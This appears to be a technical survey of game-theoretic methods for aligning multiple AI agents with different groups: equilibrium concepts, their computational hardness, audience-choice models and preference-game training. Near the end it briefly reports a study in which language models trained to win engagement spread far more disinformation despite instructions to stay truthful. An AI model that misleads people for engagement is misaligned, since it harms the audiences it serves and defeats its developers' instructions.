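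Better data would not fix this, since the agents reach 0.3 even with perfectly accurate rewards. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which each person delegates to one agent. They distinguish failures of control, where an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation between agents. They prove that even with perfect control, a game with two players and two actions can have a single equilibrium that loses almost all of the achievable welfare. For example, if the table's 0.7 is changed to 0.99, its 0.3 to 0.01 and its 0.1 to 0, pushing is still the only equilibrium, but it leaves each group with 0.01 instead of 0.99.

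Sourbut and colleagues also prove that nearly identical preferences are not enough either. The traveller's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, illustrates why. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, but each player gains by going just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

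In the booking example, giving both agents a combined reward, the average of the two groups' values, solves the problem. Each agent then gets 0.7 when both share, 0.55 when only one pushes and 0.3 when both push. Sharing is better whatever the other agent does, so share/share is the only equilibrium.

The choice between separate and combined rewards still matters despite a theorem by Mu and colleagues. They prove that a joint policy that maximises the sum of the agents' learned rewards is a Nash equilibrium of a game where every agent receives the same true global reward. The proof also assumes that when an agent makes a change that its own expert prefers, the other agents' combined loss is smaller than that agent's gain. This assumption fails in the booking example, where an agent that pushes against a sharing agent gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.6.

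Zhang and colleagues' theory concerns agents with separate rewards, but their practical method standardises the agents' predicted rewards, adds them up and trains the team on the total.

### When every agent has the same reward

A shared reward removes the conflict between agents, but they can still settle on a poor outcome. Suppose a drafting agent and a checking agent must each use either an old or a new message template, and both receive the average of the groups' values as their reward.

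| | Checker uses old | Checker uses new |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter uses old | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drafter uses new | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A Nash gap of zero does not guarantee the best shared reward. If both agents use the old template, the gap is zero because either one would lower the shared reward from 0.6 to 0.2 by switching alone. The gap is also zero when both use the new template and receive 0.8. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently picks the new template 40% of the time, and the expected reward is only 0.44. Mu and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that changes one agent's policy at a time for as long as its expert approves. If both agents started with the old template, this procedure would stop at 0.6.

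When agents share a reward, any joint policy that maximises it is an equilibrium, so developers can judge a team mainly by the reward it achieves. They can also train from several starting points to look for a better equilibrium.

A small but nonzero gap can be even less informative. Suppose two agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and both receive 0.01 times the lower number, plus 0.005 if the numbers differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 100, which gives each agent 1. If both choose 0, they receive nothing, but neither can gain more than 0.005 by changing its choice alone. The Nash gap, which adds the two possible gains, is therefore only 0.01. Sourbut and colleagues prove a related result, with each agent's error measured as a fraction of the payoffs available to it. They show that, however small the permitted error, there is a game whose exact equilibria are all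 ideal but which has an approximate equilibrium close to the worst possible outcome.

The equilibrium the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With the shared reward in the template example, an agent does better with the new template if the other uses it more than 40% of the time. Separate rewards can make the better equilibrium harder to reach. Suppose each agent gets 0.8 if both use the new template, 0 if it uses the new one alone, and 0.6 if it uses the old one, whatever the other does. An agent then does better with the new template only if the other uses it more than 75% of the time.

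Game theorists call the new template the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because it gives both agents a higher reward, and the old one the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it is the safer choice when an agent is unsure what the other will do. Noisy independent learners tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Giving both agents the average of their two rewards would lower the threshold from 75% to 37.5%.

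Averaging does not help if two templates are equally good. Garrido-Merchán points out that a central planner can treat a team with a common payoff as one agent choosing joint actions, but this does not determine which of several optimal joint actions separately trained agents will pick. The agents may learn different templates. The developers then need to train the agents together or impose a convention.

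### Choosing between separate and combined rewards

The case for a combined reward is strongest when one organisation controls all the agents. A hospital that trains both booking agents has little reason to make them compete for slots if competition gives each group a reward of 0.3 and a combined reward would give each group 0.7. To combine the rewards, however, the hospital has to put them on a common scale and choose a welfare function.

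Maximizing the average reward can hurt a group. If sharing were worth 0.5 to each group instead of 0.7, the average would peak at 0.55 when one agent pushed and the other shared, which would leave one group with 0.1. Separate rewards would still lead to 0.3 each. Maximizing Nash or egalitarian welfare would lead both agents to share, so the example is an argument against the average more than against combining rewards.

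Separate rewards make more sense when the agents belong to different organisations. If two companies each run a booking agent for their own customers, no one can impose a combined reward, and either company could gain by retraining its agent to push harder for its customers. The equilibrium then serves as both a training target and a prediction of how the agents will behave. Separate agents also give each group a representative that does not trade away its interests, which may matter for trust even when a single developer could achieve better measured results.

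Even when agents work well together, developers still need to compare welfare across the groups. Sourbut and colleagues show that if each agent shares its principal's preferences and the team achieves the highest total agent reward, the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals. It need not maximise the principals' total welfare, because the agents' rewards may be on different relative scales from the principals' welfare.

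Developers can also mix the two kinds of reward. Hao and colleagues write each agent's reward as

uᵢ = αᵢ · (own value) + (1 − αᵢ) · (team value)

In the booking example, if the team value is the average and both agents have the same α, share/share is the only equilibrium when α is below 1/3, and push/push is the only one when α is above 5/9. Between those values, one agent pushes and the other shares in any equilibrium where neither randomises. Each agent can therefore put up to a third of the weight on its own group and both will still share, but a moderately higher weight could leave one group much worse off than the other.

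A transfer between the agents would also work. If an agent that pushed against a sharing agent had to give that agent 0.4, the pushing agent would end up with 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would get from sharing. The sharing agent would end up with 0.5, more than the 0.3 it would get from pushing back. The transfer changes only the rewards used in training, unless the groups also receive compensation.

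### When several agents change together

The Nash gap measures only what an agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In the booking example, the gap is zero at push/push, even though each agent would gain 0.4 if both switched to share/share.

Joint deviations can also be harmful. Suppose three agents divide a budget of 1 by majority vote, and all vote for equal shares. No single agent can change the result, so the Nash gap is zero. But two of them could vote together to take half each and leave the third agent's group with nothing.

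This matters in practice for language models because several agents may run on the same model. Updating that model changes all of them at once, so the assumption that one agent changes while the others stay fixed poorly describes the training.

In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Many games do not have one, including the booking example. Both agents would gain by leaving push/push together, and at least one agent would gain by deviating alone from any of the other three outcomes. Checking for coalition deviations would also require data on what happens when several agents change their strategies at once.

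### Why a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. Larger games are hard even when the developers know every reward exactly.

Complexity theorists classify the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium using PPAD, a class of search problems in which an argument about paths guarantees a solution. NP-completeness, the usual way to describe hard problems, doesn't fit because it applies to questions about whether a solution exists, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. In the standard PPAD example, the solver gets the start of a path in an enormous directed graph and short programs that compute the next and previous points. The task is to find another endpoint. One must exist, but following the path can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general.

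*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain the idea of the proof, which is to design a two-player game whose equilibria simulate, gate by gate, the circuits that define the path. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are much easier and can be solved by linear programming.

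The result also limits what training can achieve. If agents that each optimise their own reward always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, simulating their training would solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. Unless such problems have fast algorithms, every training method of this kind must be slow or fail to reach an equilibrium on some games.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium reduces the computation only to a degree. With payoffs between 0 and 1, there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises over on the order of (log N)/ε² actions, where N is the number of actions each player has and ε is the most that either can gain by deviating. An algorithm can search through all such combinations in time N^O((log N)/ε²). With N = 1000, far fewer than the possible replies of a language model, and ε = 0.1, (log N)/ε² is about 690. Halving ε quadruples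 it. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that no algorithm can do substantially better as ε shrinks, assuming two conjectures about PPAD.

Faster algorithms exist if the tolerance is large. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest tolerance achieved by a known polynomial-time algorithm is about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. A tolerance of 0.31 is too large to be useful in the booking example, because no agent there can gain more than 0.3 by switching, so all four outcomes would count as approximate equilibria.

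Assuming a version of the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, Deng and colleagues also prove that the problem gets harder with more players: for any fixed tolerance below 1, there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm works. Since a tolerance of 1 would accept every joint policy, this means that no polynomial-time algorithm can provide even a very weak guarantee for large teams. Two preprints from 2026, one from OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, refute the original hypothesis by giving faster algorithms than it allowed for a logic problem called 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues note that these results do not directly contradict the PPAD version, which is already compatible with speedups of that size.

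These worst-case results explain why the methods with the best guarantees are often impractical, though a particular team's game may be much easier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm behind their main theorem is not computationally efficient, and Nika and colleagues replace the Nash target with a coarse correlated equilibrium to get a faster method.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

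At a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium allows any probability distribution μ over joint actions, as long as no agent would gain by opting out in advance and always playing some fixed action instead:

Σₐ μ(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σₐ μ(a) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action aᵢ′

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition. The inequalities are linear in μ, so in a one-step game a linear program can find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Requiring independence would add a nonlinear constraint, which is what makes Nash equilibria hard to compute.

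Agents can also find a coarse correlated equilibrium by learning. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. If every agent keeps its average regret below ε, then picking a past round at random and repeating its joint action gives a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε.

For example, suppose two agents, each serving one group, can claim a single urgent slot each day. If exactly one claims it, that agent gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.3. If both or neither claim it, the slot goes unused and both get 0. If the agents let a fair coin that both can see decide who claims the slot, each gets 0.6 on average. If only one agent followed the coin, the other would average 0.45 by always claiming the slot or 0.15 by never claiming it, so neither gains by ignoring the coin. Without a coin, the only equilibrium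 that treats the agents equally is for each to claim the slot 75% of the time, which gives each an average of 0.225.

The agents need the shared coin during deployment as well as during training. If each tossed its own, half the time they would either clash or leave the slot unused. The expected reward would fall to 0.3, and each agent could gain 0.15 by always claiming the slot. The common signal could be a random seed that both agents receive or an instruction from a coordinator. This is easy to arrange inside one hospital, but two companies would have to agree on who generates the signal and trust that nobody manipulates it.

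The equilibrium is "coarse" because agents decide whether to opt out before they see the signal. Suppose a signal assigns both agents template A 90% of the time and template B the other 10%. Each agent gets 1 when both use A and 0 when both use B. An agent gets 0.5 if it uses template C while the other uses B, and every other mismatch gives 0. Following the signal earns an average of 0.9. Always using C would earn 0.05, and no other fixed choice beats 0.9, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an agent that has just seen the signal for B would gain by switching to C. Deployed agents do see the signal before they act, so developers may want a correlated equilibrium, a stricter version in which following the signal is still best after seeing it. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often credit no-regret training with reaching the stricter version when it guarantees only the coarse one.

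In games with several steps, even a coarse correlated equilibrium can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that finding one is PPAD-hard if the game has no fixed end and the policy must be stationary, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) that this remains true when only one of two players influences how the state changes. The problem becomes tractable if the policy can also depend on the time step, because an algorithm can solve the last step first and work backwards. Zhang and colleagues and Nika and colleagues both use a fixed number of steps and allow this dependence, so the hardness results do not apply to their settings.

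Moving to a coarse correlated equilibrium makes the target easier to compute but does not solve the booking problem. An agent earns more by pushing than by sharing, whatever the other agent does, so if a signal ever assigned it to share, it would gain by opting out and always pushing. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore push/push, where each group still gets 0.3.

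## Agents that choose which groups to serve

So far, developers have decided which groups each agent answers to. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang and colleagues instead let competing social media accounts choose their own mixtures of groups. The paper's theory covers many agents and many groups at once, but the agents don't learn what the groups want from them. The platform rewards agents for attracting attention, and groups matter only as potential audiences.

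### What an agent gains and loses

An agent's mixture combines language models, each fine-tuned to write like one group, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Choosing a few weights is much simpler than choosing among all possible texts, so the equilibrium is easier to calculate.

With w_m for the weights of agent m, its payoff is

u_m = β_A (a · w_m) − β_I (w_mᵀ C w_m) − β_D Σ_{j≠m} (w_m · w_j)

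The first term rewards the agent for reaching an audience. The list *a* gives each group's attractiveness, and β_A measures how strongly the platform rewards attention.

The last term penalises an agent for serving the same groups as other agents. The overlap w_m · w_j is 1 if two agents both serve the same single group, and 0 if they have no group in common. A larger β_D strengthens the penalty.

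The middle term is the inconsistency penalty. Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix C, written c_ij, measures how much the models of groups i and j disagree on survey questions. Wang and colleagues set each diagonal entry to the sum of that group's disagreements with all the others. With this choice, the penalty simplifies to

wᵀCw = Σ_{i<j} c_ij (wᵢ + wⱼ)²

An agent that serves only one group is therefore still penalized for that group's disagreements with groups it ignores. This makes the term more a penalty for serving controversial groups than for sending mixed messages. The diagonal entries also make the payoff concave, which the theory requires. If these entries were zero and there were only two groups, an agent would always do best by serving just one group.

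### The equilibrium where all agents behave alike

Suppose every agent gives some weight to every group. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by moving a little weight from one group to another, so the marginal payoff must be the same for every group. Wang and colleagues solve this condition to get

w* = (2β_I C + (M − 1) β_D I)⁻¹ (β_A a − λ* 1)

Here M is the number of agents, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. λ* is the shared marginal payoff, set so that the weights add up to 1. Except at a finite number of coefficient ratios, this is the only interior equilibrium, meaning one with no zero weights, and all the agents use the same weights. If the formula gives a group a zero or negative weight, there is no interior equilibrium, and at least one agent must ignore at least one group.

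Take two groups with attractiveness 0.7 and 0.3. There is only one disagreement, c, and the inconsistency penalty is c(w₁ + w₂)² = c whatever the agent does. It therefore has no effect on the agent's choice, and the formula becomes

w₁ − w₂ = 0.4 β_A / (β_D (M − 1))

Three agents with equal coefficients each put a weight of 0.6 on the majority and 0.4 on the minority. With two agents and β_A three times β_D, the difference between the two weights would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Each agent then serves only the majority, whatever the other does.

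Adding agents makes the weights more equal. With equal coefficients and 11 agents, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so the minority's weight is well above its 30% share of attractiveness. This is because an agent earns the full 0.7 for serving the majority no matter how many others do the same, while the penalty for overlap keeps growing. If the agents serving a group instead divided its audience equally, the weights would settle near 0.7 and 0.3 with many agents. The balance between groups therefore depends on the form of the platform's penalty for crowding as well as its strength.

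Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, analyses a related game in which a type of content becomes less valuable to each producer as more producers make it. He proves that stronger competition makes content more diverse, but still less diverse than is socially optimal. The two-group game also produces less diversity than is optimal. If all agents must use the same weights, their total payoff is highest when w₁ − w₂ is half its equilibrium value. The equilibrium difference is larger because an agent that moves towards another's audience imposes the overlap penalty on both of them but considers only its own half. With two agents and equal coefficients, the best shared weights are 0.6 and 0.4, while the equilibrium weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

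### When the agents divide the groups between them

The two agents can do even better by serving different groups. Their payoffs are shown below, with every coefficient equal to 1 and the constant inconsistency penalty left out.

| | Second agent serves majority | Second agent serves minority |
|---|---|---|
| First agent serves majority | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| First agent serves minority | 0.3, 0.7 | −0.7, −0.7 |

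Both ways of dividing the groups between the agents are equilibria. The agent serving the minority gets 0.3 and would get −0.3 if it switched to the majority, while the agent serving the majority would fall from 0.7 to −0.7 by switching. Neither agent would gain by serving a mixture of the two groups instead. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent gets 0 because it gains 0.58 from its audience and loses 0.58 to overlap. Both agents therefore do better when they divide the groups, and the total weight on the minority rises from 0.6 to 1.

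The example doesn't depend on equal coefficients. Two agents have an interior equilibrium when β_A is less than 2.5 times β_D, and the split is also an equilibrium in all those cases. With three agents and equal coefficients, two can serve the majority and one the minority. They then get −0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, compared with −0.5 each at the symmetric equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless focus on interior equilibria because, they say, a zero weight makes exclusion "inevitable by definition". But they introduce political exclusion as all agents ignoring the same group, and a zero weight for one agent does not imply this. In the split, each agent ignores one group, but every group has an agent that serves it.

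Their appendix on boundary equilibria describes a numerical method but does not supply the missing argument. The method gives each agent a small bonus, of size τ, for spreading its weights, and then looks for weights at which no agent can do better by changing its own. As τ shrinks, the solutions approach Nash equilibria. Each agent has its own weights, so the method can find a split. In the example above with τ = 0.1, one solution has both agents putting about 0.67 on the majority. In two others, one agent puts almost all its weight on the majority and the other puts about 0.002 there.

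Agents that learn independently are also more likely to end up at the split. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent gets 0 whatever weights it chooses, so it has no incentive to stay there. Suppose small errors in training move the first agent's weight on the majority to 0.71 and the second's to 0.69. The first agent now gains by moving further towards the majority, and the second by moving towards the minority. If each keeps following its own gradient, their weights move apart until the first agent serves the majority and the second serves the minority.

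If the weights are read as probabilities, the two-group game is a symmetric congestion game, in which players choose resources that cost more as more players use them. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) proves that such games have exactly one symmetric equilibrium when costs strictly increase. It also notes that independent learners need not stay symmetric, and cites earlier work showing that under a common family of learning rules, strict equilibria are stable and mixed ones are not. The split is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that deviates does worse. The paper's method can make agents converge to the symmetric equilibrium by adding a penalty for differing from the average. In the two-agent example, that convergence would lower the agents' payoffs from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0 each.

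Similar results hold for recommender systems. In the model from *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), producers make no profit when they all work in one genre but can profit when they specialise.

### Whether people can choose an agent

The split works well for the minority only if its members can use the agent that serves them. Someone choosing between two social media accounts can follow the one that suits them, but a patient from the minority whose hospital runs only the majority's agent would be better off if both agents gave the minority a weight of 0.3.

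*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes this choice in its model. AI providers with their own aims first commit to how their models will converse, and each user then picks a provider and decides what to do with the information. The main condition is that each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one per user, and that each user's interests are roughly a non-negative combination of the providers' parts for that user. No single provider has to share a user's interests, but the providers must be misaligned in sufficiently different ways.

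If providers can personalise their models, this condition guarantees that every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. The guarantee fails if each provider must offer everyone the same model. A provider may then withhold information because of how some users would act on it, and in some equilibria no user learns anything useful. Wang and colleagues' agents face this restriction because each has one set of weights for everybody. Personalisation would let an agent serve both groups without making either accept a mixture.

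Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset of US survey answers, to check the condition their theorem assumes, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added providers, although some groups remained harder to match. The test does not show that real providers compete as their model describes.

### Whether language models would find the split

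Copies of one model may often choose the same group, because they tend to reason alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models open-ended prompts, such as "name a city", and rewarded some of them for giving a different answer from another player. With that reward, two copies of the same language model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. Pairing different models reduced the agreement, so companies that build on the same base model are probably more likely to target the same audience than companies that don't.

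Stronger models seem to do better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play each other once, without communicating. They scored the lowest-paying symmetric equilibrium as 0, the best joint outcome as 1 and the worst as −1. In games where players gain by choosing different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The researchers did not test the stronger models in games with four or more players, where most open-weight models did badly once each player had three actions.

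Both experiments tested single decisions by models that had not trained on the game. The results are therefore better evidence about agents that choose an audience from a prompt than about agents that adjust their weights over many rounds, where small initial differences can grow.

### Exclusion in the fitted models

Wang and colleagues calculated interior equilibria for three datasets to see when a group would be excluded. POLITICS has six groups, one for each combination of political leaning (left, center or right) and source (news outlets or social media). The groups are five world regions in CultureBank and five personality traits in the Big Five dataset.

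For the first two datasets, they reused models from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), each a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fine-tuned on one group's texts. For the personality traits, they fine-tuned eight base models themselves. All of this training used ordinary text prediction, without any comparisons. A model trained on left-leaning news learns how those outlets write, which may differ from what their readers would want from an AI system.

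Wang and colleagues then used OpinionQA to estimate a and C. A group's attractiveness is the average match between its model's answer probabilities and the survey answers. They call groups with high attractiveness prevalent, but the measure does not count members, so a small group whose model gives popular answers would score highly.

They varied two of the coefficients on a logarithmic scale while fixing the third at 1, and classed a group as excluded if its interior weight fell below 0.05. Exclusion occurred in large connected regions or bands of coefficient values. On CultureBank, it mostly affected North America, while Africa, Asia and South America kept substantial weights. For the personality traits, the excluded group depended on the base model. For example, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking mainly excluded neuroticism, while Qwen3-7B mainly excluded openness.

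With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, neuroticism was the most attractive trait but also disagreed most with the others, so a strong inconsistency penalty pushed its weight towards zero. The same effect can be seen in a three-group example where the largest group has an attractiveness of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.5 with each of the other two groups, which have an attractiveness of 0.25 each and agree with each other. With two agents and β_A = β_D = 1, the largest group's interior weight falls from 0.5 with no inconsistency penalty (β_I = 0) to 0.29 when β_I is 0.5 and zero when β_I is 1.5. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the "tyranny of the middle" because moderately attractive groups that disagree little with the others keep their weight most reliably.

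They also conclude that reasoning models make exclusion worse. Averaged over the five traits, the excluded area covered 4.54% of the grid for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.51% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. As a share of the area that has an interior equilibrium, the figures were 5.04% and 1.13%. The reasoning model therefore has an interior equilibrium on about 90% of the grid, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.

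This undermines the comparison. On the other 55% of the grid, at least one agent gives some trait no weight, which Wang and colleagues regard as exclusion but leave out of the 0.51%. If those areas count, the ordinary model excludes at least one trait on at least 55% of the grid. The reasoning model does so on at most about 33%, which is the total if its excluded areas for the five traits never overlap. The contrast between the larger models is more convincing, because they all have interior equilibria on more than 90% of the grid. Among these models, exclusion covered 3.72% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.21% for both Qwen3-7B and Mistral. But the estimates came from the probabilities the models assigned to survey answers, so none of the models was reasoning about which audience to serve.

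The two-group example shows how the maps can both overstate and miss exclusion. With two agents, when β_A is between 2.25 and 2.5 times β_D, the minority's interior weight is below 0.05, so the map would mark exclusion. But in that range the agents could also split the groups between them and leave nobody out. Above 2.5 times, both agents ignore the minority, but the map would be blank because no interior equilibrium exists.

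Increasing the reward for diversity reduced exclusion. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, raising β_D from 0 to 1 removed much of the area where conscientiousness was excluded. When β_D is 0, no agent's payoff depends on what the others do, so exclusion results from each agent separately solving the same problem, not from competition. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such maps to test their incentives before deployment. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, had proposed a similar audit for recommendation algorithms, based on the equilibria of content creators who compete for exposure.

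A platform would currently have little reason to trust the exact boundaries. Wang and colleagues calculated the equilibria from fitted models and did not observe deployed agents choosing their audiences. They also don't establish how much text or survey data is enough to fit the models, and small estimation errors can change which groups are classed as excluded. With two agents and β_A twice β_D, attractiveness values of 0.7 and 0.3 give the minority a weight of 0.1. Estimating those values as 0.73 and 0.27 would lower the weight to 0.04 and wrongly class the minority as excluded.

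Real agents can also compete in ways other than choosing weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and misaligned behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. An agent that only chooses how to mix fixed models of each group cannot learn to mislead the group it serves, so the equilibrium weights would not reveal this kind of harm.

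## Preference games: policies that no rival policy is preferred to

Competition can also be used to train a single policy to serve many people or groups. The preference game is designed for this, and its main advantage is that it still has a solution when no reward can describe the population's overall preferences.

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose three groups rank three replies differently.

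| Share of population | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

The majorities form a cycle. A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

No single reward can represent this cycle. If developers fit one anyway, the ranking they get depends on how often they compared each pair. If they collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the replies by total wins and puts B first, even though 65% of people prefer A to B. If nine in ten comparisons are between A and B, the fit puts A first.

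The preference game has a solution that does not depend on this mix, provided the data cover every pair. This solution, called the von Neumann winner, is a policy that answers A 50% of the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. A rival that always answered A would gain 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 when this policy answered B and lose 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 when it answered C, so its net gain would be zero. The same holds for a rival that always answered B or always C, and so for any mixture of the three.

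In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each reply a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities do not follow the sizes of the groups. B is the favourite of 35% of people but appears only 20% of the time, while C is the favourite of 25% and appears 30% of the time. The guarantee that no rival policy is preferred applies only before the policy picks a reply. Once it has answered A, 60% of people would have preferred C.

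### What a majority leaves for everyone else

When there is a clear majority, the same target can leave the minority with no influence. If 60% of people prefer A to B and these are the only replies, the equilibrium policy always answers A, because any policy that sometimes answered B would lose to it. The other 40% never get the reply they prefer, and the same would be true if they made up 49%.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty that softens this. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the underlying game to work by Dudík and colleagues in 2015 on learning from comparisons between actions. Munos and colleagues' version for language models, Nash learning from human feedback, adds KL regularisation:

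J(π, π′) = P(π preferred to π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The policy π maximises J and its rival π′ minimises it. Both pay for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the price. At the equilibrium,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y preferred to π*) / β )

Each reply starts from its reference probability and gains weight according to how often people prefer it to the policy's own replies. In the 60/40 example, A's win rate is always 0.1 higher than B's, so the penalty multiplies the reference odds of A by e^(0.1/β). If the reference policy is evenly split and β is 0.1, B appears 27% of the time. Lowering β to 0.02 cuts that to 0.7%. But if the reference policy answers B 90% of the time, B still appears 77% of the time with β at 0.1.

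The minority's share therefore depends heavily on two settings unrelated to the minority's size. β affects how replies are divided between patients and clinicians, though nobody would choose it as a way to divide them fairly. The penalty also weakens the guarantee that no rival policy is preferred. A rival that always answers A beats the 73/27 policy by 52.7% to 47.3%, and the policy avoids losing only when the rival is penalized for its distance from the reference.

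### How self-play reaches the equilibrium

The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. The simplest version of self-play samples replies from the current model, finds which ones people prefer, and makes those more likely. In the cyclic example, a model that mostly answers A can learn to answer C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. With suitable updates, the average of past policies approaches the equilibrium, but to deploy that average, developers would have to keep every checkpoint and draw one at random for each prompt. They would much rather have a guarantee that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, which is known as last-iterate convergence.

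Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, get one by making the model look ahead. Each update starts with a trial step against the current policy. The model then goes back to where it was and takes the real step, using the trial policy as its opponent. Reacting to where the opponent is heading, and not to where it is now, damps the circling. With exact preferences, they prove that

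KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π_0)

after T updates, where π* is the regularised equilibrium and the learning rate η is at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1) for |Y| possible replies. With three replies and β = 0.1, the bound halves about every 49 updates. With 1000 replies, halving takes about 14,000 updates, and a language model has vastly more than 1000 possible replies. The theorem is a good reason to expect looking ahead to help, but it cannot tell anyone how long to train. Noisy preference estimates also add an error that further updates do not remove, and the error grows as β shrinks.

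Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues proposed, trains against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, it approached the equilibrium quickly and then levelled off at some distance from it.

The theory behind EGPO requires replies drawn uniformly from everything the model could write. Tiapkin and colleagues object that this is impractical when the replies are sentences, and Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current model at a high temperature. Tiapkin and colleagues instead analyse plain self-play on the model's own samples. They prove that the latest policy converges with high probability if β is large enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. With a smaller β, the updates may be unstable.

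A proximal-point method removes the condition on β. It adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the policy, which makes the game stable enough for self-play to solve approximately. The method then replaces the copy with the new policy and repeats. Once the copy stops changing, the extra penalty is zero, so the policy has reached the equilibrium of the original regularised game. A practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the model's past weights as the copy. The proofs still assume that the policy depends on its parameters in a well-behaved way. This holds for a simple table of probabilities, but nobody has established it for a large neural network.

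Some researchers drop the symmetry between the players. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds. Tiapkin and colleagues cite two such proposals from 2025. If the follower sees only the leader's policy, the order makes no difference to the unregularised game, because the von Neumann winner already guarantees half against any response. The order matters if the follower sees the actual reply. In the cyclic example, the follower could then always choose the reply that beats the leader's, so the leader would do best to answer A, which loses by the smallest margin. This version of the game seems to fit a system that drafts a reply and then revises it better than one that has a single attempt.

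### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

Real training runs follow only part of this theory. Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method from 2024, has a theoretical version, with a convergence guarantee for the average of its policies, and a practical version. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) presents a re-implementation of the practical version, based on runs from 2024.

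In each of three rounds, the model writes five replies to each prompt and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o then scores all six from 0 to 6. Pairs of replies are kept for training if their scores differ enough, usually by at least two points. The model trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

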